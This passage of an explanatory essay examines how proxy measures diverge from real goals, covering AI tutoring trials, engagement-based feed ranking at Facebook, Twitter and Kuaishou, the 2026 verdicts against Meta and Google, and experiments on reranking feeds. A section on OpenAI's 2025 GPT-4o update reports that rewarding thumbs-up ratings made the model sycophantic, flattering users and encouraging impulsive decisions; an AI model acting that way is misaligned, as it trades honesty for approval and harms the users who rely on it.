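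One group practised with GPT Base, a plain chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had guidance from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. A control group had only ordinary materials such as the textbook. Everyone then took an exam without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results, which the table expresses relative to a control-group score of 100:

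| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| Plain chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 227 | about 100 |

A school that judged by practice scores would rank the plain chatbot above no AI, even though pupils who used the chatbot learned the least. The researchers attribute this to pupils using it as a crutch.

The redesign prevented nearly all the learning loss that the plain chatbot caused. Pupils who used it more than doubled their practice scores, but did not do measurably better in the exam than pupils with a textbook. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from withholding answers and how much from the teachers' guidance. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. This helps pupils who study the explanations, but it also raises the scores of pupils who copy answers.

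In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the causal evidence on generative AI in education. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection met their standard. They concluded that AI seems better for learning when pupils use it to understand material than when it produces the work for them, but neither use has consistent effects.

Several of the 2026 trials in the review complicate the lesson that a tutor should withhold answers. Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from a chatbot, and those who got the answer and an explanation at once scored higher on a later test than those who had to work through hints first. Fütterer and colleagues found that adding prompts about motivation or study strategies to a chatbot did not improve learning among 241 German pupils.

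The largest school trial of an AI tutor in the review, by Oreopoulos and colleagues, covered 6,997 American pupils aged roughly 11 to 14. The tutor gave hints and explanations on a maths platform. Pupils who had it worked more slowly, answered fewer questions and had learned no more overall when tested later. The tutor did help with one practised item when pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. That rule changed what the platform rewarded, because pupils could no longer progress just by finishing.

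Two other trials found clearer gains. In Sierra Leone, teachers of 1,423 pupils used Google's Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, with pupils working in pairs towards goals their teacher set. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Pupils who were already stronger gained more. Google helped run the trial. In Taiwan, Chung and colleagues gave 770 high school pupils the same AI tutor for a five-month programming course, but for some of them chose the order of the exercises according to how they worked. Those pupils scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the rest on an exam taken without AI.

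Outside trials, pupils mostly choose how to use AI. Rismanchian and colleagues examined 3.2 million interactions on an online maths platform before and after ChatGPT's release (their paper is titled "Faster Completion, Less Learning", according to FutureEd). Older students began to spend less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. On supervised tests, their odds of answering the first kind correctly fell by about 25% relative to the second, enough to lower an 80% chance to about 75%. The study can't identify who used AI. A platform that measured only speed and completed exercises would have recorded progress despite the weaker test results.

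Even an exam that pupils take without AI doesn't measure everything that matters. Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet on whether gains last over the long term, and little on whether AI narrows or widens the gap between pupils. In a Turkish trial with 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils, Sungu and colleagues gave some of the teachers a chatbot for preparing lessons and other work. These teachers mostly used it to generate materials and barely revised them. Their pupils' average exam scores did not change, but the pupils became less motivated and less confident, even though nobody had told them that their teachers were using AI.

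## Content platforms: attention in place of what users and society value

Social media platforms may want to show people posts that users will be glad to have seen, but they mostly record engagement: clicks, comments, shares and time spent. A school can set an exam to find out whether practice scores reflect learning, but platforms rarely have a comparable way to check whether engagement reflects what users value.

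### How a feed puts posts in order

Users of X, formerly Twitter, write about 400 million posts a day, and each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025). Software removes clearly illegal material, then selects some posts for each user and ranks them. The company wants to keep people entertained so that they see more advertisements, but that goal is too vague to determine which post should come first. The company therefore predicts small user actions that it can record. In April 2023 Twitter's formula covered ten of them, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025).

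For each post, a model estimates the probability $P(a)$ that this user will take each action $a$. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight $w_a$, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest scores first:

$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a\,P(a)$$

Here are two invented posts, a friend's photo of a new puppy and a political argument, with two sets of weights:

| Action | Chance for the photo | Chance for the argument | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
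|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 30% | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Reaction emoji | 10% | 6% | 1 | 5 |
| Long comment | 1% | 6% | 1 | 30 |

With equal weights, the photo scores 0.41 and the argument 0.17, so the photo comes first. With unequal weights, the photo scores 1.10 and the argument 2.15, so the argument comes first. The predictions are the same in both cases and could be perfectly accurate. Someone has to decide how many likes a comment is worth, and more data on what people click won't settle that.

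### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook adopted the unequal weights in early 2018, when it began to rank its News Feed by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts that start conversations. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said research had found that passive viewing, notably of video, was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. He expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

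Another, less public reason was that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported this in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, based on leaked documents.

Facebook built the first version of the formula in just over a month. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff chose the weights by surveying more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about how, so Facebook added multipliers for closeness, such as 0.5 for interactions between members of the same group and 0.3 for those between strangers. If strangers wrote all the responses to the invented political argument, its score would fall to 0.65 and the puppy would rank above it again,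 but the argument would keep its full score if friends wrote them.

Staff also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to estimate how many more posts people would write as a result. The weight on a comment therefore partly reflected how well comments kept people posting, which is different from how much the comments meant to people.

A comment earned 30 points if it was "significant", meaning it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. "You people make me sick" would qualify, but "Congratulations" would not. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society pointed out that the documents contain no mention of asking people about the content of posts or comments. The measure had poor content validity, in the sense used in the first section, because it covered who was talking and how much they wrote but not the quality of the conversation.

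### What Facebook's staff found

The change did some of what Facebook wanted. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on Facebook declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but a 2019 research note that Metz describes lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose.

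When data scientists repeatedly surveyed Facebook users in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive material was spreading while self-care articles and animal stories did poorly. One BuzzFeed list about white people's supposed failings had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. A Facebook researcher then found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The same pattern held for 13 other publishers and sites.

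Political parties adapted too. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Parties in Spain said they were trapped in negative campaigning.

Publishers and political parties had reasons to blame Facebook for their lost traffic or their own conduct, so their complaints are weaker evidence than the company's surveys of users. A Facebook spokesman also noted that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. The evidence shows that Facebook's own data scientists thought the MSI formula was rewarding the wrong conversations, but not that MSI made whole countries angrier.

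Facebook cut some of the weights. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", promoted posts that were likely to get comments or further shares as people reshared them. In early tests, reducing it for civic and health information also reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending the change to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", according to a memo by the team's leader. Facebook had introduced MSI to protect well-being, but a loss of MSI was now a reason to reject the proposed fix.

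When ranking posts, Facebook originally gave the "angry" emoji five points, like every other reaction. It later cut the value to 1.5 and then, in a change planned for October 2020, to zero. Staff had also considered 0.5 and discussed with the communications department which value would be "more externally defendable". After the cut to zero, users saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity did not fall, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

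That result suggests the weight on "angry" reactions did harm for little commercial gain, but the emoji has probably received too much attention. The Cato Institute pointed out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so giving both the same weight promoted far more affection than rage. A long comment also counted as much as six "angry" reactions, whether it was furious or kind. By August 2021 Facebook was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

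Facebook had named MSI after a human good, but it still judged MSI partly by how much people used the product. When MSI reduced the number of people in India using Facebook's Android app each day, staff proposed relying on it less and recommending more video, which Zuckerberg had warned about. By late September 2018, Facebook was using a mix of MSI and video in 11 countries. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that MSI was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions".

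### Why more use can mean less value

Commercial pressure explains some of this, but a platform that cared only about its users could make the same mistake. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

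Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self and a deliberate self. The deliberate self decides whether to open the app and gets an average value of $\bar v$ from each item while still interested. For each item, the user also gives up $W$, the value of whatever else they could be doing. After each item, the deliberate self remains interested with probability $q$. With probability $p$, the item appeals to the impulsive self, which moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. They call $p$ moreishness.

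A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts until the deliberate self has had enough, and the second until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. For anyone who opens the app, the expected number of items, $T$, and the expected net value, $S$, are

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The second term in each equation is the same number of extra items. The platform counts them as engagement, and the user pays for them in lost time. If $W = 1$, $\bar v = 1.5$ and $q = 0.8$, making the content more moreish has these effects:

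| Moreishness, $p$ | Items viewed per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a session would be worth $-0.5$, so the user stops opening the app. A platform that tracked only session length would see it rise steadily until the user suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness changes, the level that maximises use leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero.

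Longer sessions can also mean that the user is better off. If the content held the deliberate self's interest for six items instead of five, and $p$ stayed at zero, sessions would again average six items, but the user would gain 3.0 instead of 1.5. The platform can't tell from session length alone which of these has happened.

The two effects often occur together, because gripping content can also be better content. If each item's value rises with moreishness, from 1.5 when $p = 0$ towards 2.3 as $p$ approaches 1, the user's net value climbs from 2.5 to a peak of 3.5 at six items a session, then falls. Use keeps rising until sessions reach almost 11 items, at which point the user gains nothing. The office's speed target followed the same pattern, helping at first and then doing harm.

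The model treats what a person's deliberate self prefers as their real interest, which is a philosophical choice. Some people would defend an aimless evening of videos even on reflection. The model also assumes that users can judge in advance what a visit is worth. Users who underestimate the app's pull would keep opening it even when it left them worse off, so the platform would not see them leave and learn of the problem that way.

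### What Twitter users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared two versions of Twitter users' feeds to find out whether the platform's ranking differed from what people would choose. The 806 American participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm chose for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants rated all these tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. For each tweet, they reported the emotions it expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

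Following angry people doesn't fully explain the differences between the feeds, because the comparison feed contained only accounts that the person followed. The researchers also registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which left them less room to pick out favourable results.

The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move a feed from the median of chronological feeds to about the 68th percentile. Hostility towards the reader's political opponents was 0.24 standard deviations higher. In their 2023 preprint of the same title, Milli and colleagues report that, on average, 11.6% of the algorithm's tweets were hostile in this way, compared with 8.5% of the chronological ones. People also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's tweets.

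Participants said they wanted tweets like the algorithm's slightly more than chronological ones overall, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed. On a scale from $-1$ (no) to 1 (yes), the algorithm's political tweets averaged 0.47 and the chronological ones 0.52, so people still wanted the algorithm's choices, only less. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm kept people on the platform for longer. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by participants' answers, anger and hostility fell. The next section discusses this kind of ranking.

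The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and rating tweets one at a time is unlike scrolling. The chronological feed also reflects more than users' deliberate choices, because people often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. This could hide some of the algorithm's long-term effect.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh et al., 2026) suggests one reason for the gap. The study compared the stated values of 715 American X users in autumn 2024, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the ranking promoted had a correlation of $-0.15$ with users' own. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well. The posts they replied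 to hardly did, because people often reply in order to object, and among Democrats the correlation for replies was slightly negative.

Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Like Facebook, the company gave heavy weight to an action that can mean either "I value this" or "this is outrageous". Epstein and colleagues think this could create a loop in which people object to a post, the algorithm shows them more like it, and they object again. They haven't tested that explanation directly, and their data on individual behaviour included only 961 likes, reposts and replies, of which 6.8% were replies.

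It is less certain whether such feeds have a lasting effect on people's attitudes. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that ran for up to three months and found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on hostility between parties. In a field experiment on X by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), however, people moved to the algorithmic feed used the platform more and adopted more conservative policy priorities, according to Nature Asia's summary. Moving people back to the chronological feed did little to change their views. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led some users to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in either feed.

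### The 2026 verdicts against Meta and Google

In March 2026, two American juries considered whether platforms had harmed young people. One, in Los Angeles, found Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming a young woman's mental health by designing their services to be addictive. She said she had become addicted as a child. The verdict was worth $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

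Meta and Google asked the judge to overturn the verdict. Meta relied on Section 230, an American law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and argued that the woman had been addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms themselves (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The judge refused their requests on 9 June (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026).

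In the other case, brought by the state of New Mexico, jurors ordered Meta to pay $375 million. They found the company had knowingly damaged young users' mental health and hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its services. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million and ordered new protections, as Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. Meta said it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers and would appeal.

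The evidence about Meta's objectives is much firmer than the evidence about harm because it comes from the company's own executives and staff, though Meta can dispute what their statements imply. Mosseri told CNN in 2018 that Facebook had been "slightly overvaluing how much time people spend on our platform", conceding that time spent was part of what it rewarded. The leaked notes show that staff judged a ranking change by daily users and sessions, and that Zuckerberg put engagement ahead of a proposed fix.

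Whether a platform harmed a user depends on what would have happened otherwise. A teenager who uses an app for hours a day can become ill for many reasons, even if the company was trying to maximise time spent. The Los Angeles jury decided whether the platforms had harmed one person, so its verdict can't be used to estimate how many other users they have harmed. The New Mexico verdict covers many children, but it also rests on sexual exploitation and concealment, which are separate from how a feed ranks posts.

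Meta's Section 230 argument raises a related question about whether content or design keeps people on a platform. Other people write the posts, but Meta chooses their order and features such as autoplay, which starts the next video by itself. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, both content and design affect how hard it is to stop, and session length doesn't show how much each contributes. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing people the same posts with different rankings or with autoplay switched off.

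*New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Judge Biedscheid's order limits users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and requires warnings on the platforms and restrictions on AI chatbots. The measures are to apply over five years. The time limit works like the minimum hours for explanation in the earlier office example. It protects some time for sleep, homework and friends without anyone having to put a value on them. Within those three hours, though, Meta could still rank posts by whatever keeps a teenager scrolling, and the limit wouldn't affect a teenager who uses Instagram for two hours a day. The order covers only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline, and Meta can't apply the limit until it works out which users are under 18.

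## Adding surveys and social outcomes to ranking objectives

A platform that doubts whether clicks show what people value can survey its users. When Milli and colleagues reordered Twitter users' tweets by what the users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell. But their participants rated every tweet. Few people would do that each time they opened an app, so a platform that ranks by such answers has to predict most of them.

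### How a few answers score every post

The usual tool is an item-level survey, a question about a single post, such as "Is this post worth your time?" The platform puts it to a small random sample of users. A model learns which kinds of post and user go with which answers, much as other models learn to predict likes, and then estimates an answer for everybody else. The platform can add that estimate to its ranking formula as one more term with its own weight, $w_s$:

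$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a\,P(a) + w_s\,P(\text{favourable answer})$$

Someone still has to choose $w_s$, and if it is tiny the survey will hardly change what people see.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a one-day workshop that included staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven already used surveys like this. One platform said its predictions typically had a weak correlation, about 0.2, with people's real answers. If both follow a normal distribution, then of two posts, the one with the higher prediction is the one the user would rate higher only 56% of the time. A weak predictor is more useful when there are many posts to choose from. Out of 100 posts, the post with the highest prediction would, on average, get a rating half a standard deviation above the mean.

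Results also depend on how the question is worded. Platform staff said that "Does this post make you angry?" and "Would this post make people angry?" often get different answers. "Worth your time" is a low bar, so most people choose four or five out of five. To address this, YouTube offered mostly superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding". Wording can also serve a purpose that users don't know about. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A company can more easily defend demoting a post because users disliked it than because the company thinks it is false.

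Surveys can capture values that engagement metrics miss. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of whether users would say in a survey that a post was "worth your time" to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

### A satisfaction question for short videos

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes EASQ, a more ambitious system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. A small panel under a video shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" with the answers "satisfied", "dissatisfied" and "uncertain". It appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point.

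Kuaishou shows the question on about 0.5% of views, and users click on fewer than 2% of those panels, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. If one model learned from clicks and answers together, the clicks would swamp the answers. EASQ therefore trains two connected networks:

1. The main network learns from behaviour, such as watching and liking, which of two videos to put first.
2. A questionnaire network learns to put videos that users called satisfying above those they called dissatisfying. It has its own parameters, which training on clicks cannot overwrite.
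3. An extra penalty links the two. It shrinks as the main network favours the satisfying video more strongly than the questionnaire network does.

The total that training minimises is

$$L = L_{\text{behaviour}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{questionnaire}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{link}}$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the answers count. Only the main network's score ranks videos in the app.

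Li and colleagues tested EASQ for seven days on 5.1% of the main traffic, in two parts of the service:

| Change compared with the existing ranking | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Time in the app | +0.40% | +0.34% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.04% | +0.04% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |

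The gains in satisfaction are small. If they are relative and 80% of answers were "satisfied" before, the larger gain would raise that share to about 80.7%. Kuaishou has since put EASQ into regular use.

Li and colleagues count watch time and retention among their measures of satisfaction, and treat longer stays in the app as a sign of "sustained user value". But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, sessions can lengthen either because people enjoy the content more or because they find it harder to stop. Satisfaction and watch time rose together in the test, so it doesn't show which one Kuaishou would choose if they conflicted.

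The question also covers only one video at a time. Someone could be satisfied with each of sixty videos and still regret staying up to watch them. Cunningham and colleagues describe surveys about a whole session, which come closer to measuring that regret, but platforms find it harder to connect the answers to particular posts.

*Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Kuaishou system, UAME, which addresses what the paper calls satisfaction label bias. The bias is in the labels that come from behaviour, not in the survey answers, so a ranking model that learns from clicks, watch time and likes will go wrong wherever those signals differ from how satisfied users would say they are. UAME estimates how uncertain each score is. Uncertainty is high when the signals disagree, for example when people watch a video to the end but don't like or share it. Training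 then gives more weight to pairs of videos with high uncertainty.

Across 3 million samples, the uncertainty correlated at 0.65 with the gap between the behavioural and questionnaire rankings. This is good evidence that conflicting signals help locate the bias. However, the method gives little weight to videos on which the signals agree, so it would miss a video that people watch, like and share but later wish they hadn't seen.

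Shao and colleagues found that, on past data, UAME's rankings matched questionnaire answers better than EASQ's did. But when they tested UAME on live users for seven days, with 5% of traffic for each comparison, they reported only retention, viewing and interactions such as likes. Retention rose by 0.009% and 0.015%, and long views by more than 1%. Kuaishou adopted this system too.

### Flattery and the thumbs-up button

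Adding user approval to an objective can also displace another value. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it then used in ChatGPT, partly by rewarding it for thumbs-up ratings from users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people at the expense of being honest or useful. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

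OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a request, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI believes that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes in the same update, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

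Invented scores for two replies show how this can happen. A user with no savings announces a plan to resign tomorrow.

| | Frank reply | Cheering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward signal | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Thumbs signal | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Total, with 70% of the weight on the main signal | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Total, with 40% of the weight on the main signal | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The frank reply has the same scores in both totals. It loses because the signal on which it scores higher has a smaller share of the weight. A thumbs-up reflects how a reply felt to read, and users usually give it long before they learn whether the advice was good.

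OpenAI's new version of the model did well on standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the company's release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI had not told its expert testers to look for it. Some of these testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the model. The user trial could not have shown whether the testers were right, because it mostly measured whether people liked the answers, which the new reward signal also measured.

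OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the model was behaving badly and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and said that behaviour problems could block a launch even when user trials looked good. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also promised changes to training. The company did not say it would stop using thumbs ratings, which it called often useful. Its explanation was an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change in the update contributed to the problem.

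### Ranking feeds to reduce hostility

Users may be satisfied with a feed that makes them despise their neighbours, so a platform would have to measure goods like social trust separately to protect them. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically shift broad outcomes, such as well-being and polarisation, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" was meant to protect well-being, but when the company surveyed 100,000 people, it found no difference between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Averages can hide larger effects, since an average change of 1% might be a 10% change for a tenth of users.

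Around the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds, and for others removed reshared posts, political advertisements or some of the posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes measurably reduced polarisation. The chronological feed also reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, and increased the share of untrustworthy content among the posts people saw by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

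Those experiments changed where posts came from or how they spread. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) instead tested reordering posts by what they said. Affective polarisation is dislike of people who support the other party. The researchers recruited 1,256 X users in summer 2024 and reordered their feeds with a browser extension, so they did not need X's permission. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four.

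For a week, the extension pushed flagged posts far down some people's feeds and added more flagged posts to others'. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw less hostility became 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. People who saw less hostility also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the study.

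Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement when people saw less hostile content. In their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), these people liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These differences could be due to chance, but losing a sixth of its likes would matter to a platform. The experiment was too small to show that X could make this change without reducing engagement.

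### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. A browser extension applied these five algorithms to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people who used the sites on a computer. The experiment had 9,386 participants and ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Each participant got one of the five rankings on all three platforms, except for the control group, which kept the normal feeds.

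| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarisation index |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks and outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
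| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 SD |
| All five together | | −0.027 SD |

The combined result is very small, at about 0.03 standard deviations, which would move a person from the middle of the control group to about the 49th percentile for polarisation. On the 100-point scale, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points, partly because they became cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, but that figure measures only feelings about the other party.

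The evidence that this small effect is real is mixed. Stray and colleagues planned the combined analysis in advance, and the estimated effects of all five rankings are in the same direction. But they had ten main outcomes, and the polarisation result was significant only at the 5% threshold. Ten independent tests at that threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive even if the rankings have no effect. Only about 40% of participants answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropping out depended on the ranking. The agreement with Piccardi and colleagues' result makes a real effect more likely.

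The earlier null results at Meta don't contradict this finding. A simple comparison would need about 21,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.027 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues needed fewer because they compared each person's answers with that person's earlier ones. The experiments also tested different changes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* points out that showing people more posts from the other side differs from showing them posts that both sides might value.

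The effects on time spent varied by platform. People used Facebook for 22 fewer seconds a day and Reddit for 12 fewer, but X for 19 more. The researchers do not know why X differed. The increase suggests that a platform's existing ranking may not be the best one even for keeping people on the site, so improving social outcomes need not always reduce the time people spend there.

The new rankings also made the platforms slightly less pleasant to use. An index of people's experiences, which covers meaningful connections, useful learning and upsetting events, fell by 0.038 standard deviations. It fell most for Add News (0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064). Both inserted posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow, and news about political opponents can be depressing. A platform that judged rankings by user experience would probably have rejected Add News, even though it had the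 largest estimated effect on polarisation. Choosing a ranking therefore involves deciding how much unpleasantness to accept for a small gain in tolerance.

General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. There was no detectable effect on well-being, empathy between parties or support for political violence. Even people whose feeds contained extra news were no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

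Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking, because it would also reach people on phones and because politicians and journalists would adapt their posts to it. Publishers and political parties adapted to Facebook's 2018 ranking formula, though not in the way the company hoped. If a platform uses a language model to rank compassionate-sounding posts higher, some people will learn to write insults in a compassionate tone.

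### Less toxicity, more loneliness

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a University of Warwick working paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that hiding toxic posts worsened users' mental health. Their browser extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. It treated content as toxic if at least a third of human raters would be likely to call it rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to drive people out of a conversation.

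Among the 664 people in the main analysis, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the control groups. The share with at least moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12 percentage points. One control group had a similar amount of content hidden at random. This had no effect on mental health, so hiding posts did not in itself cause the harm. Symptoms were still higher six weeks after the main survey.

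The most likely explanation is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Even a rude post from a cousin tells you what your cousin is thinking about. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances. It was close to zero for political independents and for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussions are organised by topic.

This is one fairly small experiment on people who use social media mainly on computers, and the main analysis includes only about half of those who enrolled. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.25, so the true effect could be modest. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no change in well-being, but it measured cheerfulness and energy rather than symptoms, and only one of its five rankings deliberately moved toxic posts down. The two projects also shared software and several researchers.

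Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues do not conclude that platforms should stop moderating. They cite evidence that removing hateful content reduces hate crimes, which benefits people who may never see the posts. Their experiment measured only effects on readers. They suggest putting warnings on toxic posts and letting users choose whether to view them, or moderating posts from acquaintances more lightly than those from influencers and institutions.

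### Sleep reminders that raised late-night use

In 2022 one of China's largest short-video platforms recruited 28 celebrities to record friendly clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised these clips' ranking scores for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost ended for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed.

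*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) followed 200,000 of the platform's users. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Only 18% of the boosted group received a clip, so the estimated increase in late-night use was much larger, at 93%, for those who saw one because of the boost. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign.

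Luo and colleagues attribute the increase in use to what the recommender learned from the reminders. The system had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to discover that those users liked them. When they watched the clips, the system recorded an interest and recommended more entertainment. The share of recommendations rose for games, anime and sport and fell for news and books, and most of these changes lasted after the boost ended. But the changes were small. Games rose from 3.92% of recommended videos to about 4.07%, so it is hard to be sure that the new mix accounts for the whole increase in use.

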